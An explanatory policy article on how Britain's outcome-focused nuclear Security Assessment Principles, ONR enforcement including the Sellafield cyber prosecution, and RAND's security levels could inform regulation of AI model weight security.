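# The UK's Nuclear Security Assessment Principles as a Model for Regulating AI Weight Security

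## What are the Security Assessment Principles, and why compare them with AI security?

The Security Assessment Principles (SyAPs) are the criteria Britain's nuclear regulator uses to judge whether a company protects its nuclear material, sites and secrets well enough. The regulator, an independent public body called the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), published the principles in March 2017 and revised them in March 2022. They cover only civil nuclear security, so they can be applied to artificial intelligence only by analogy.

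ONR (2023) calls the SyAPs the world's first outcome-focused framework for nuclear security. Outcome-focused regulation specifies the result a firm must achieve and lets the firm choose and justify the means, whereas prescriptive regulation specifies the measures themselves. For a store of plutonium, a prescriptive rule might demand a fence three metres high and a patrol every hour, which an inspector could check by measuring the fence and reading the guards' logbook. An outcome-focused rule might demand that no intruder can reach the plutonium and get away with it before armed police arrive. The operator could choose its own combination of walls, sensors and guards, but it would have to show that the combination works, and the inspector would have to judge whether its case is convincing. Lancaster University, describing its *Independent Review of the Office for Nuclear Regulation's Security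 Assessment Principles*, likens the prescriptive approach to a checklist and notes that nuclear security regulation had mostly worked that way, in Britain and abroad, until 2017.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, hold model weights that criminals and foreign states may want to steal. Weights are the learned numbers that encode what a model can do. A government that wanted these companies to guard their weights could specify either the measures they must take or the result they must achieve. British nuclear security is a useful case because its regulators have tried both approaches in turn, under essentially the same law.

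### The law and the firms it covers

The *Energy Act 2013* established ONR and defines its security purposes. These cover civil nuclear premises, the nuclear material on them, and the equipment and software that people use with that material. They exclude premises that serve mainly defence purposes, according to the Act's official notes. ONR is also responsible for reactor safety, workplace safety on nuclear sites, transport, and accounting for nuclear material under international treaties. ONR's *Corporate Plan 2026/27* (2026) gives its budget for all this work in 2026/27 as £110.8 million.

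The duties on companies come from an older text, the *Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003*. According to ONR's guide for its inspectors, *Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003* (2022), officials had recognised by the late 1990s that the existing rules were weaker than they should be, and that the security regulator lacked independence because it was in effect part of an organisation it regulated. The government set up a separate Office for Civil Nuclear Security in October 2001, and later made the new regulations under the 2001 anti-terrorism act. The regulations made non-compliance a crime. ONR took over as the security regulator under the 2013 Act.

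ONR calls anyone with duties under the regulations a "dutyholder". The company responsible for a nuclear site must have a security plan that ONR has approved and follow it. It must report security incidents within 24 hours, and its staff and contractors must pass vetting. Firms that transport nuclear material also need ONR's approval. A court can punish a serious breach with up to two years in prison, a fine, or both.

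The regulations treat firms differently depending on how much nuclear material they hold. A firm with more than 500 grammes of unirradiated plutonium is in the top category, and one with between 15 and 500 grammes is in the second. For uranium enriched to 20% or more, the top category starts above one kilogramme.

Sensitive nuclear information (SNI) has its own regime, which is the part of nuclear security regulation closest to AI. SNI includes information that could be used to enrich uranium, as well as other information that needs protection in the interests of national security. The duty to protect it applies wherever in the United Kingdom it is held, so an engineering consultancy that designs part of a nuclear building can be a dutyholder without handling any uranium. Such a firm must maintain whatever security is necessary to minimise the risk of loss, theft, unauthorised disclosure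 or unauthorised access. The same duty covers software for enriching uranium. Information that someone has already lawfully made public, anywhere in the world, is exempt.

Holders of sensitive information probably outnumber everyone else in the system. The Regulatory Policy Committee checks the British government's estimates of what regulation costs business. Its *New internal guidance* (2017) put the number of firms potentially affected by the 2017 change at 299. Only 31 of them were dutyholders at civil nuclear sites, and another 18, all carriers, were expected to revise their plans. Most of the remaining 250 presumably held sensitive information but no nuclear material.

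### What ONR replaced in 2017, and why

Before the SyAPs, inspectors worked from the National Objectives, Requirements and Model Standards (NORMS), which specified the arrangements that sites had to make for physical security, personnel, information and transport. The 2003 regulations did not require this prescriptive approach, because a duty to do what is "necessary" to minimise the risk of theft is closer to an outcome than to a checklist. According to ONR, regulators first applied the law prescriptively for clarity and because both the industry and the regulator had limited capability at the time. In 2017, the guidance on how to judge compliance changed, but the regulations stayed fundamentally the same.

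ONR gave its reasons for moving away from prescriptive regulation in the foreword to the first edition, which is reprinted in ONR's *Security Assessment Principles for the Civil Nuclear Industry* (2022). The main reason was that companies had become much better at managing security since 2003 and no longer needed detailed instructions, though ONR gave no figures for the improvement. ONR also wanted to make clear that companies are responsible for security, and to bring security into line with nuclear safety, which it already regulated without prescription. It expected firms that could choose their own methods to innovate more and respond faster to a changing threat. The industry had also grown too varied for one set of measures, with some firms designing new reactors and others running or dismantling old ones.

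The first of these reasons matters most for AI. ONR says that prescription suited the years when neither the regulator nor the industry was very good at the job, and that the industry was given more freedom later. Anyone who proposes to start AI companies on an outcome-focused regime has to explain why the companies could skip the prescriptive stage, or show that they have already been through it.

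The SyAPs are formally guidance to inspectors, and ONR warns that they are not sufficient as a design standard. Their ten fundamental principles cover areas including leadership and organisational culture, supply chains, cyber security, guarding and emergency response. Some requirements stayed fixed. Staff vetting still follows the Cabinet Office's minimum standards, and a company cannot interpret for itself what information ONR requires when deciding whether someone may hold a security clearance.

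According to the RPC's opinion on the cost of the switch, ONR estimated that reading the new documents would cost £210,000. It counted 92 pages of principles, 40 pages of annexes, 526 pages of technical guides and a 30-page transport manual, and assumed that people read 200 words a minute and need three readings to understand them. ONR estimated that rewriting security plans would cost £680,000, assuming that 49 firms would each spend 600 hours on the work, half of which they would have spent anyway, at £47.86 an hour.

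ONR did not put a value on the benefits, but calculated that a saving of 44 hours would cover the costs. This presumably means 44 hours per firm, since the total cost equals more than 18,000 hours of staff time at that wage. The firms it consulted thought the estimate was conservative. The RPC validated a net cost to business of zero.

That zero deserves some caution because it follows from classifying the change as "permissive", meaning that firms would adopt the new guidance only if they found it beneficial. Yet the same assessment assumed that every civil nuclear site would rewrite its plan within three years. The figure was also a forecast of costs to business, made before the change took effect, so it is not evidence that the new system saved money or improved security.

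The 2022 edition kept the design but adjusted parts of it. ONR widened the principle on staff competence to cover human performance generally, including workspaces, equipment and procedures. It added a principle on how companies manage changes to their security arrangements, as part of a plan to make approvals more flexible. It also slightly changed how companies rank the importance of their security systems.

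This still appears to be the current edition. ONR's *Guide for smaller dutyholders to the application of the Security Assessment Principles* (2025), reissued in July 2025, has a diagram updated to match this edition. ONR (2025) has announced a review of the Safety Assessment Principles, but that is a separate document with a similar name. ONR intends to modernise its guidance in 2026/27, though its corporate plan does not mention the SyAPs.

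The wider nuclear system is under pressure to become less prescriptive. According to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules*, a taskforce commissioned by the Prime Minister wants a review of guidance to "restore" a genuinely non-prescriptive system. The word "restore" suggests that a regime meant to be non-prescriptive can still accumulate prescriptive rules.

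### Why the theft of model weights matters

A model's weights are stored in files, which totalled several terabytes for the largest models of 2024. That year, the American research organisation RAND set out the case for guarding them in *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND (2024) argued that weights combine all the expensive parts of building a model: the data, the computing power and the improvements in method. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the files pays none of this, but needs the model's architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

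The main worry about stolen weights is harm to the public, more than lost revenue. A developer can monitor and restrict people who use its model through its own service, but it can't control a stolen copy. If the model can help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, the public suffers the harm. By RAND's count, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly. RAND excluded models whose developers had published the weights, since guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing. The UK exempts nuclear information that is already public for a similar reason.

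To work out how much protection would be enough, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and national security agencies, and defined five categories of attacker by "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, describes these as ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced nation-state operations. The researchers then listed 38 ways to steal weights, from ordinary methods such as guessing passwords or exploiting outdated software to bribing staff, planting a spy among job applicants and armed break-ins. They estimated how feasible each method was for each category of attacker on a scale of 1 to 5.

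The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, follow from those scores. A developer at SL3 can withstand attackers up to OC3, a group that includes skilled hackers and disgruntled employees. A developer at SL5 can withstand the most capable states. RAND placed the defence against each method at the level matching the weakest attacker able to use it, meaning one who scored above 1 for that method. Eight of the 38 methods were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for stronger attackers, so defences against them appear only at the upper levels. The researchers then adjusted the lists with the experts, partly to provide several layers of defence in case one failed.

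RAND's scheme therefore contains both styles of regulation. SL3 sets an outcome, withstanding an OC3 attacker, and its benchmark lists measures that RAND thought would roughly achieve that outcome. A regulator could make either the outcome or the list binding, and the resulting regimes would be quite different.

RAND's experts largely agreed about what weaker attackers could do but disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5, partly because the best state operations rarely become public. RAND thought it prudent to assume that its estimates might understate the threat. The estimates also describe what was feasible in 2024, and AI is changing that. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, warns in an undated essay that AI models will increasingly help attackers with few resources. If so, a list of measures that once kept out an OC3 attacker may no longer be enough, while the outcome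 it was meant to achieve stays the same.

The essay, which shares authorship with the RAND report, also describes what developers had promised. Google DeepMind planned to raise its security to SL2 for models that substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 would stop professional but opportunistic attackers, but not cybercrime syndicates or insiders. According to the essay, OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. The essay describes published commitments, and either company's actual security may have been better or worse. Companies also revise such policies, so the essay doesn't show what their commitments are in late 2026.

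Its explanation for the low promises is that a company bears only a fraction of the harm a theft could cause, and falls behind its rivals if it spends heavily on security and they do not. Both are standard arguments for regulation, whatever the regulator's style. The top of the scale poses a different problem. When IFP published the essay, it judged that no existing facility could make full use of a frontier model and also defend it against the most capable states, and it put the cost of building full-scale SL5 data centres in the tens of billions of dollars.

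## How does the regulator judge security without prescribing the measures?

The government describes the attackers that a nuclear site has to withstand, and inspectors use the SyAPs to judge whether the company's protection would achieve the required outcome.

ONR arranges the document in layers. The top layer is ten fundamental principles, worded as things dutyholders "must" do because they reflect British law, treaty obligations and international good practice. Five concern the organisation: leadership, culture, human performance, supply chains and reliability. The other five concern operations: physical protection, cyber security, the trustworthiness of staff, guarding and emergency response. The next layer is 38 delivery principles, worded with "should", which inspectors use to judge whether a plan is adequate. Seven key plan principles, such as making a site secure by design and building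 several layers of defence, apply across the whole plan. Eight more cover how a company writes and maintains the plan.

Even the delivery principles are very general. Under Principle 7.1, which is a single sentence, dutyholders should manage cyber and information risk effectively. The detail is in the guidance for inspectors. ONR's *Effective cyber and information risk management* (2024) has about 18 pages of advice on that sentence, including dozens of questions to ask. Inspectors pick only the principles relevant to each site, and ONR tells them to give the overall balance of security priority over satisfying each principle.

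### From the threat to the required outcome

A required outcome means little until someone has specified the attacker, because a wall that stops a protester may not delay a trained team with explosives. The UK government does this in the design basis threat (DBT), which describes the capabilities of the attackers that companies must design and test their protection against. According to ONR, it covers attempts to steal material for an improvised nuclear bomb or a device that spreads radiation, to release radiation through sabotage, and to compromise information or technology that would help with either. ONR considers insiders one of the most serious threats, because they already have authorised access.

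The published guidance reveals little of what the DBT contains. ONR's guide for smaller dutyholders has a sample table whose entries include a lone terrorist and "50% of DBT insider". ONR doesn't explain the figure, but it may mean that some sites plan against a scaled-down version of the threat.

According to ONR's *Security modelling and simulation software to support risk decision-making* (2024), planners give the DBT a probability of one, meaning that they assume the attack will happen. A company therefore cannot argue that an attack is too unlikely to be worth the cost of stopping. The government reviews the DBT every year and revises it every three years. Between revisions, ONR expects companies to gather their own intelligence about new threats, in proportion to their size and the harm an attack could do.

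The company then works out what an attacker could want from its site. For theft, the category depends on the quantity and form of the nuclear material. For sabotage, the company must identify its "vital areas", where damage could cause an unacceptable release of radiation. The cooling equipment at a power station could qualify even if it contains no nuclear material. SNI and computer systems have their own categories, based on the consequences if someone compromised them. Moving material in or out can change a site's category, so the company also needs a way to notice such changes.

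Under what ONR calls the graded approach, a higher category means stronger protection, more thorough analysis by the company and closer attention from inspectors. ONR also looks harder at anything novel or uncertain, and at companies with a poor compliance record.

Each category has a security outcome, which is the result the protection system must achieve. ONR pairs the outcome with an indicative security posture, which describes the typical qualities of a system that can achieve it. The company must show that it achieves the outcome, but the posture is only guidance. A company may use a different design if it can show with confidence that the design works.

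ONR withholds the tables that define outcomes and postures, but it has published part of the link between them. The link appears in a scheme for ranking "security functions", the jobs such as detection, delay and response that a protection system has to do. ONR suggests that companies consider ranking them like this:

| Category of function | Posture it needs to achieve | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | Fortified | 1 or 2 |
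| B | Robust | 2 or 3 |
| C | Routine | 3 or 4 |

Lower numbers evidently mean more demanding outcomes, though none of the four is publicly defined. Outcome 2 appears beside both Fortified and Robust, so presumably two functions at the same site can need different strengths.

The class of a piece of equipment depends on the category of the function it performs and how much it contributes to that function. A principal means of performing a Category A function is Class 1. Equipment that contributes significantly to a Category A function, or is a principal means of performing a Category B function, is Class 2, and any other contributor is Class 3. If detecting intruders were a Category A function, for example, the main alarm system would be Class 1, and cameras that gave guards significant help in confirming alarms would be Class 2. A higher class calls for higher standards of manufacture, maintenance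 and testing. ONR tells companies to ignore backups when they categorise a function, since a spare alarm doesn't make detection less important.

### Designing and testing the protection

ONR wants companies to first reduce what an attacker could gain, and then add defences. A company might hold less nuclear material, delete information it no longer needs, or encrypt the information it keeps. It then layers barriers, sensors, guards and staff checks, so that an attacker who defeats one layer still faces the others.

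ONR expects every site to assess how well its physical protection would achieve the required outcome, but does not prescribe a method for this "vulnerability assessment". *Vulnerability Assessments*, an industry guide for non-specialists from National Nuclear Laboratory and Global Nuclear Security Partners, describes the usual steps. A team maps the routes an attacker could take to each target, and compares the time the attacker would need with the time the site would need to respond. If the barriers beyond the first alarm would hold intruders for ten minutes and armed police would arrive in eight, the site has two minutes to spare.

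The margin is only as reliable as the two timings. The guide recommends using test data from the National Protective Security Authority, the government's technical authority on physical security, where available. The team also works through specific attack scenarios, and at the most dangerous sites it should add another method, such as a tabletop exercise, a computer simulation or a mock attack. Sites in the top three categories for nuclear material have someone outside the team review the assessment before it goes to ONR. A company should repeat the assessment after a major modification, or if the site's category, the DBT or an assumption underlying the assessment changes.

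A company that is free to choose its methods may still hesitate to use a new one because it doesn't know what the regulator will accept. Computer simulation is an example. The National Nuclear Laboratory asked ONR to consider it as a routine way to evaluate physical protection, since it can run many attack scenarios and rely less on individual experts' opinions. American government departments already used such tools extensively, but only a few British dutyholders had tried them. ONR had no guidance on simulation and recognised that uncertainty about its expectations could be an obstacle. Its expert panel supported simulation as an optional addition to existing methods, but warned that the results depend on the data and the user, and that sites with low hazards may struggle to justify the cost.

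### The security plan and ONR's decision

The company makes its case in a security plan. ONR suggests that smaller sites begin with a "security case", which describes what the site holds, who might attack it and what outcome it must achieve. The main body consists of claims, arguments and evidence. One of ONR's sample claims is that the company has adequate resources for its security work. To support this claim, the company would explain how it worked out what staff it needs and how it would cope without a key person. Its evidence might include an organisation chart and a resilience plan.

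ONR also wants the plan to identify where the company has been optimistic or is uncertain, and warns against using it to justify decisions managers have already made. If the site falls short of the required outcome, the company lists the remedy in the plan's "security improvement schedule", and ONR can hold the company to the schedule's deadlines.

ONR may assess only a sample of a security plan before approving it. The size of the sample depends on the risks, on recent events at the site or similar ones, and on ONR's confidence in the company's leadership and in how it produces plans. According to ONR's *Nuclear Security Inspections* (2023), parts of an approved plan may never have been assessed, and inspectors can still question whether the arrangements are adequate on later visits. Approval gives limited assurance because it rests partly on trust in the process that produced the unchecked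 parts.

The company can choose its security measures before ONR approves its plan, but afterwards the 2003 regulations require it to follow the plan. The plan in effect becomes a set of prescriptive rules that the company has written and ONR enforces. If the company has committed in the plan to having guards search every vehicle, an inspector can check whether they do.

A site can comply with a plan that doesn't work, so ONR also evaluates demonstration exercises, in which the site responds to a simulated event based on the DBT. The inspection team chooses what to judge and doesn't have to accept the company's criteria for success. If the response is inadequate, the team decides whether the site must repeat all or part of the exercise. ONR can respond to failings of any kind with anything from persuasion to formal enforcement, including prosecution, which it used in the Sellafield case.

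Plans also have to change, and by default a company must submit every amendment to ONR. It can avoid this by ranking changes according to the damage a badly conceived one could do. ONR approves the ranking process as part of the plan, and then has to approve only the highest-ranked changes. ONR warns smaller companies that developing such a process may take more work than it saves.

### Where companies can depart from the guidance, and where they can't

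A dutyholder may submit a plan that differs from ONR's expectations, and ONR tells inspectors to consider it on its merits. The dutyholder has to show that its approach achieves the same outcomes as the principles would. ONR may examine such a plan in greater depth, and suggests that dutyholders planning a substantial departure discuss it with the regulator first. This scrutiny is reasonable, but it probably steers cautious dutyholders towards the standard approach.

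The standard approach can also resemble a checklist. ONR says it may be appropriate for smaller sites to confirm that each area meets the indicative posture, and offers a sample table that marks a storage area "compliant" for delay, detection and other functions. A small company with little security expertise could easily treat the guide as a template, although ONR says that it is not one and that following it does not guarantee approval.

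According to National Nuclear Laboratory and Global Nuclear Security Partners, a dutyholder may set ONR's guidance aside and develop a different method based on the underlying law. They add that, because the system is non-prescriptive, the SyAPs are not guaranteed to succeed.

ONR allows companies some flexibility at older sites but does not exempt them. If a site was built to older standards, ONR considers whether other measures make up for what the buildings lack. A company must still achieve a proportionate outcome even if the site will soon close.

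Vetting is the main exception to the freedom to choose security measures. In addition to the government's minimum standards, ONR has annexes that set mandatory clearance levels for staff, specify who may approve the basic pre-employment checks, and cover visits to sites. These are three of the 13 annexes that ONR withholds from the public and shares only with people who need them and can protect them. The other ten define the categories, outcomes and postures for physical and cyber protection. The secrecy is understandable, since an attacker could learn from their tables what to expect, but it means that outsiders can follow the procedure but can't tell how demanding the outcomes are.

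### An invented example: a server full of drawings

The company and events in this example are invented. The example gives no category, outcome or posture because the tables needed to determine them are secret.

A company stores nuclear material at a plant. Its engineers keep drawings of the alarms and cable routes on a server, and maintenance contractors log in from their own offices. The drawings are sensitive nuclear information (SNI) because they could help an intruder avoid the alarms.

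The company starts by recording what the server holds, where any copies are and who is responsible for them. ONR doesn't want cyber risk treated as only the technology department's concern, so the company makes the head of engineering the owner. It uses ONR's restricted tables to categorise the drawings and the server by the harm that would result if someone stole the drawings, altered them or made them unavailable. The category leads to a cyber security outcome and an indicative posture.

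Next, the company uses the DBT and current intelligence to work out who might want the drawings and how they would get them. It estimates the risk twice, once as if the server had no protection and once with the existing controls. The biggest weakness is the contractors' remote access. The company deletes old drawings, encrypts the rest, disconnects the server from the internet and makes contractors view the drawings at a terminal in the plant.

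Suppose the indicative posture includes automatic monitoring, which the server is too old to run. The company proposes that staff review the access records by hand every day, and must show that this achieves the same outcome. It hires testers to play the attacker. They can't get in with a contractor's stolen password, but they discover that a nightly backup copies the drawings to the ordinary office network. The company stops the backup, makes encrypted copies by hand for now, and adds a permanent replacement to its improvement schedule with a deadline. A senior manager approves the remaining risk and sets a date to review it.

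In the plan, the company claims that it keeps its sensitive information confidential, accurate and available. It argues that isolation, a short list of users and daily reviews together achieve the required outcome. The evidence includes a network diagram, the testers' report, training records and the results of a trial in which staff had to spot suspicious entries.

ONR samples this part of the plan because the monitoring is unusual. The inspector asks whether the head of engineering understands the risk, and whether anyone who accepted it was also under pressure to cut costs. The inspector also finds that nobody reviews the records at weekends. The company adds weekend reviews to the plan, and ONR approves it. A year later, another inspector finds that staff have missed the reviews on three weekends. The company has broken its approved plan, even though nobody has stolen a drawing.

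### Firms that hold sensitive information off site

If one of those contractors kept copies of the drawings at its own office, Regulation 22 of the 2003 regulations would require it to protect them, but it would not need to submit a security plan for approval. According to ONR, only five of the ten fundamental principles apply to such firms: leadership, culture, human performance, cyber security and the trustworthiness of staff. The principle on physical protection systems is not one of them, but the firm would still have to secure the room that held the drawings, because the cyber security principle covers the physical protection of information.

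The contractor would complete a questionnaire that rates its risk from very low to high, based largely on how much SNI it holds and how highly classified it is. A contractor with several offices or computer systems gets a cumulative rating, so many small holdings can add up to a higher risk. The rating determines what evidence the contractor must provide, usually through an online portal. Where appropriate, the organisation that awarded the contract approves the submission, and ONR can examine both the evidence and that organisation's checks.

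ONR's own inspections are fairly infrequent. It gives a "maximum inspection frequency" of two years for high-risk firms, three for moderate, four for low and five for very low, which appears to mean that it won't normally inspect more often than that. Inspectors can override these limits, for instance after a breach or a merger. They visit high-risk firms on site but assess very low-risk firms entirely on paper. An inspection usually aims to cover all five principles, so it tends to be broader and shallower than one at a nuclear site.

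The plant's owner, as the customer, therefore does much of the routine checking. ONR expects the owner's contracts to let the owner examine the contractor's security before and during the work and have any deficiencies put right. If the contractor accepts a remaining risk, it should tell the owner, which adds the risk to its own records.

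## How well has the approach worked in the nuclear industry?

ONR judges that Britain's nuclear sites are secure, but that their cyber security is less mature than it should be. Outsiders can check little of either judgement, because security plans, most incidents and the only independent review devoted to the SyAPs are secret. Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison with prescriptive regulation, and one would be hard to make. When ONR (2022) announced the review, it described itself as the only regulator pursuing outcome-focused regulation of nuclear security. That leaves one country to study, and the threat to its sites was changing at the same time as its rules.

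### The independent review

When ONR introduced the SyAPs, it promised the industry a review. In July 2022 it gave the work to Templar Executives, a security consultancy. The official contract notice, Find Tender's *Provision of an Independent Review of ONR's Security Assessment Principles*, records nine bidders. Nuclear specialists from Lancaster University joined the team.

ONR asked Templar to compare how Britain and other countries regulate nuclear security. Templar also had to judge whether the outcome-focused approach was effective and efficient, whether it encouraged innovation, and whether ONR and the industry had enough people with the right skills to run it. Templar could recommend simplifying or amending the principles. It asked ONR, dutyholders and international organisations for evidence.

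ONR excluded dutyholders' actual security arrangements from the review, so Templar could find out whether people who used the guidance thought it worked, but it wasn't asked to assess whether sites had become harder to attack. According to Lancaster University, the lack of a checklist makes it harder for companies to satisfy the regulator and for the regulator to evaluate what they submit.

Templar was due to finish in spring 2023. Its report and recommendations are confidential, although ONR said it would share the findings with dutyholders. In a brief public response, ONR said that the review had highlighted many areas of good practice and reflected positively on how ONR had implemented the SyAPs, and that the findings would inform its future approach. ONR mentioned no criticisms and did not say which recommendations it would accept.

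A favourable summary from the organisation under review is weak evidence. Templar had also audited and advised the nuclear sector for many years, so it knew the subject well but was not a complete outsider. The current edition of the SyAPs predates the review, so Templar's work does not seem to have led to a rewrite.

### How long the change took

*The United Kingdom's Transition from Prescriptive to Outcome-Focused Nuclear Security Regulation* (Hobbs and Parkhouse, 2023) gives a more detailed public account. Christopher Hobbs is a professor of security studies at King's College London. Tom Parkhouse is a former superintending inspector at the ONR and was its professional lead for civil nuclear cyber security, so the chapter is partly an insider's account.

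They divide the change into three periods: preparation from 2007 to 2012, transition from 2012 to 2017, and growing maturity from 2017 to 2022. By that count, ONR published the SyAPs ten years into the process. In addition to the new guidance, the regulator and the operators had to change how they understood and assessed risk, change their organisational culture, and become more professional.

Hobbs and Parkhouse conclude that a similar change elsewhere would probably take a series of small steps over a long period. This warning is more credible than praise would have been, because a former ONR official has some reason to present the change as a success.

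### The Sellafield prosecution

Sellafield, in Cumbria, manages more radioactive waste in one place than any other nuclear facility in the world, and also stores plutonium and uranium. In June 2024 the company that runs it, Sellafield Ltd, pleaded guilty to three offences under the 2003 regulations. ONR's *Sellafield Ltd fined £332,500 for cyber security shortfalls* (2024) describes each as a failure to comply with the company's own approved security plan:

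- On and before 19 March 2021, it had not arranged annual health checks by an authorised tester on its operational technology, the computer systems that run physical equipment.
- On and before 1 March 2022, it had not arranged the same checks on its information technology.
- On or before 18 March 2023, it had not adequately protected the sensitive nuclear information on its IT network.

In October 2024 the court fined Sellafield Ltd £332,500 and ordered it to pay £53,253.20 in prosecution costs. The judge put the company's culpability at the high end of medium. According to NucNet, a nuclear news agency, its chief executive apologised in a witness statement for failures spanning years.

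ONR said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses. The company told the BBC, in *Sellafield fined for cyber security breaches*, that the offences were historical and that there was no suggestion they had compromised public safety. The lack of evidence is only partly reassuring, since a company that neglects its networks may also miss an intrusion. In 2023 an ONR inspector noted that restoring normal IT operations after a successful ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, might take up to 18 months. Such an attack could also have delayed work to reduce the site's worst hazards.

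The case can be read as a failure of the regime, because a major site stayed vulnerable for years while the regulator knew about it. ONR's account supports much of this reading. The offences concerned how Sellafield managed its IT security between 2019 and 2023. ONR put the company under its highest level of attention for cyber security in 2021/22, yet the third offence ran into 2023. ONR said that the failings had been known about for "a considerable length of time" and that Sellafield had not responded effectively to its interventions and guidance.

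It is much less clear that outcome-focused regulation was to blame. Sellafield failed to do what it had said it would do, rather than choosing an unusual form of protection that turned out to be weak. A company can break a prescriptive rule in the same way while its regulator tries persuasion first. The plan Sellafield broke may even have predated the new approach. ONR had assumed that sites would take up to three years from 2017 to rewrite their plans, and it did not say whether this one was written under the SyAPs or earlier.

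The case can also be read as a success, because the approved plan gave ONR something to enforce. This is true of the two charges about annual checks, which a company has either arranged or not. The charge about sensitive information came closer to enforcing an outcome, because it depended on whether the protection was "adequate". Sellafield pleaded guilty, so ONR did not have to prove at trial what "adequate" meant, and this harder kind of charge remains largely untested. ONR could also have brought a similar case without the SyAPs, because the duty to follow an approved plan comes from the 2003 regulations.

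The fine was small for one of Europe's largest industrial complexes, and the improvement began before the court imposed it. At sentencing, ONR said it had seen progress over the previous year, with new leadership and more resources in place. The prospect of prosecution may have helped, but ONR's statement doesn't establish that.

In November 2025, ONR lowered Sellafield's attention level for cyber security from "significantly enhanced" to "enhanced", the middle of its three levels (ONR, 2025). According to ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026), it had assessed the company against seven outcomes and has since agreed five more for the company to deliver over two years. If Sellafield keeps to that timetable, it could return to routine attention in late 2027, about six years after ONR placed it at the highest level.

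### Security across the industry

Sellafield was an extreme case, but cyber security is also weak elsewhere in the sector. In October 2026, the chief nuclear inspector, Mike Finnerty, published an annual report that described the sector as operating safely and securely. *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026), a nuclear-news repost of a *New Civil Engineer* article, reports that cyber inspections had found basic capability was improving. Overall maturity was still below what ONR expected, particularly in strategy, governance, risk management, reporting, resourcing, culture and leadership.

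Most of these are failings of management, and an outcome-focused system depends heavily on good management. If a company has to work out for itself what protection it needs, its managers must understand the risk and be willing to pay to reduce it. More than nine years after ONR introduced the SyAPs, it still finds too little of this understanding and willingness in cyber security. This suggests that giving companies responsibility is not enough to make them good at exercising it. It does not show that a prescriptive system would have done better, because there is no comparable public rating from before 2017, and attackers have improved since then.

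The public record on physical security looks better. Sellafield returned to routine attention for physical security in 2024/25, according to ONR. The Civil Nuclear Constabulary, the armed police force that protects nuclear sites, took part in the demonstration exercises that ONR evaluated in 2025/26. Its governing body, the Civil Nuclear Police Authority, reported "100% success" for the force's part. That figure covers only the police, and the authority did not explain what counted as success. Finnerty wants sites to give physical security priority comparable to nuclear safety, which suggests that some do not.

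### The skill that companies and inspectors need

ONR produced a guide for smaller dutyholders because the SyAPs were demanding for companies with few security staff. Small dutyholders typically hold only Category IV nuclear material, the lowest category. ONR recognised that they often had "limited capacity and capability", and that the effort of writing a plan should be proportionate to the risk. It hoped that a more focused guide would reduce their costs and make its own assessments easier.

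A small company still has to cover all ten fundamental principles, which ONR says takes a broad range of expertise. The guide's question sets break each principle into smaller claims, which a company can use as the framework for its plan. When ONR reissued the guide in 2025, it added a paragraph on its expectations for each delivery principle.

The guide is good evidence that letting operators choose their own security measures has a drawback. A large operator can employ specialists to design an unusual system and defend it to an inspector. A small operator may benefit little from that freedom but still has to produce a reasoned case, whereas a prescriptive regime might have given it a list of required measures.

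Inspectors need expertise too, because they must judge arguments that may differ from site to site. The main public check on ONR's ability is *Office for Nuclear Regulation* (2022), a review required by the *Energy Act 2013* and published by BEIS, then the business and energy department. An independent reviewer and a team of officials studied documents, held discussions with ONR and interviewed more than 40 outside stakeholders between August 2021 and March 2022, working remotely because of the pandemic.

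The reviewers concluded that ONR was effective and had a good record of ensuring that the industry operated safely and securely. They reported that people in Britain and abroad respected its technical ability and saw it as a strong example of principles-based regulation. They also found that ONR teams sometimes worked in isolation from each other, which made them less efficient. Most of their recommendations concerned future capability and capacity, and they warned that these would matter even more if demand on ONR grew. The review covered all of ONR's work, so the praise may owe more to nuclear safety, where ONR has used principles for longer, than to security.

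Demand for staff has since grown with the government's plans for new reactors. In July 2025, ONR rated its own risk of "insufficient organisational capability" as increasing and had begun a review of its competence and capacity, according to another *New Civil Engineer* article, reposted by the anti-nuclear group CND Salisbury as *Problems with Regulator* (2025). A year later, ONR listed capacity and capability first among its four priorities and described a skills shortage across the sector. The regulator and companies are therefore probably competing for some of the same people.

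### Whether process displaces outcomes

Outcome-focused rules can still produce a great deal of paperwork if companies write documents mainly to satisfy the regulator. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce made this complaint about nuclear regulation in general. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, its leader, Fingleton (2025), argued that the system puts process before outcomes and lets people excuse poor results by pointing to "excellent" process. He partly blamed incentives, because the system punishes failure but cannot reward success.

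The taskforce explicitly excluded nuclear security from its review. Its evidence concerns safety, environmental rules, planning and related matters, so the taskforce did not find that the SyAPs have this fault. Its main complaint was that regulation makes nuclear projects slow and expensive, not that regulation fails to protect the public.

The criticism is still relevant to security because ONR modelled the SyAPs on its safety principles, and security plans borrow the claims, arguments and evidence of safety cases. Fingleton wants safety cases to be documents that dutyholders themselves use again, instead of a "paper exercise for regulatory approval". Security plans could also become a paper exercise. An inspector who accepts an unusual design risks blame if it fails and gets little credit if it saves money, so inspectors and dutyholders both have a reason to prefer long documents and familiar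 measures. ONR seems aware of the danger, since it tells smaller dutyholders to write their plans first for the people who work on the site, and then for the inspector.

According to ONR (2025), the taskforce praised the adaptability of Britain's goal-based framework in its interim report. This suggests that the taskforce objected largely to how people applied the framework, not to regulation by goals itself.

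Some of the resulting reforms will affect security, although the review did not cover it. In 2026 ONR published a policy on "relevant good practice", the established controls and standards inspectors use to judge a company's arrangements. The policy makes clear that the law does not prescribe such practice, and ONR says it will not lower security standards, as reported alongside Wangmo (2026) in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*. Across the wider programme, the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations.

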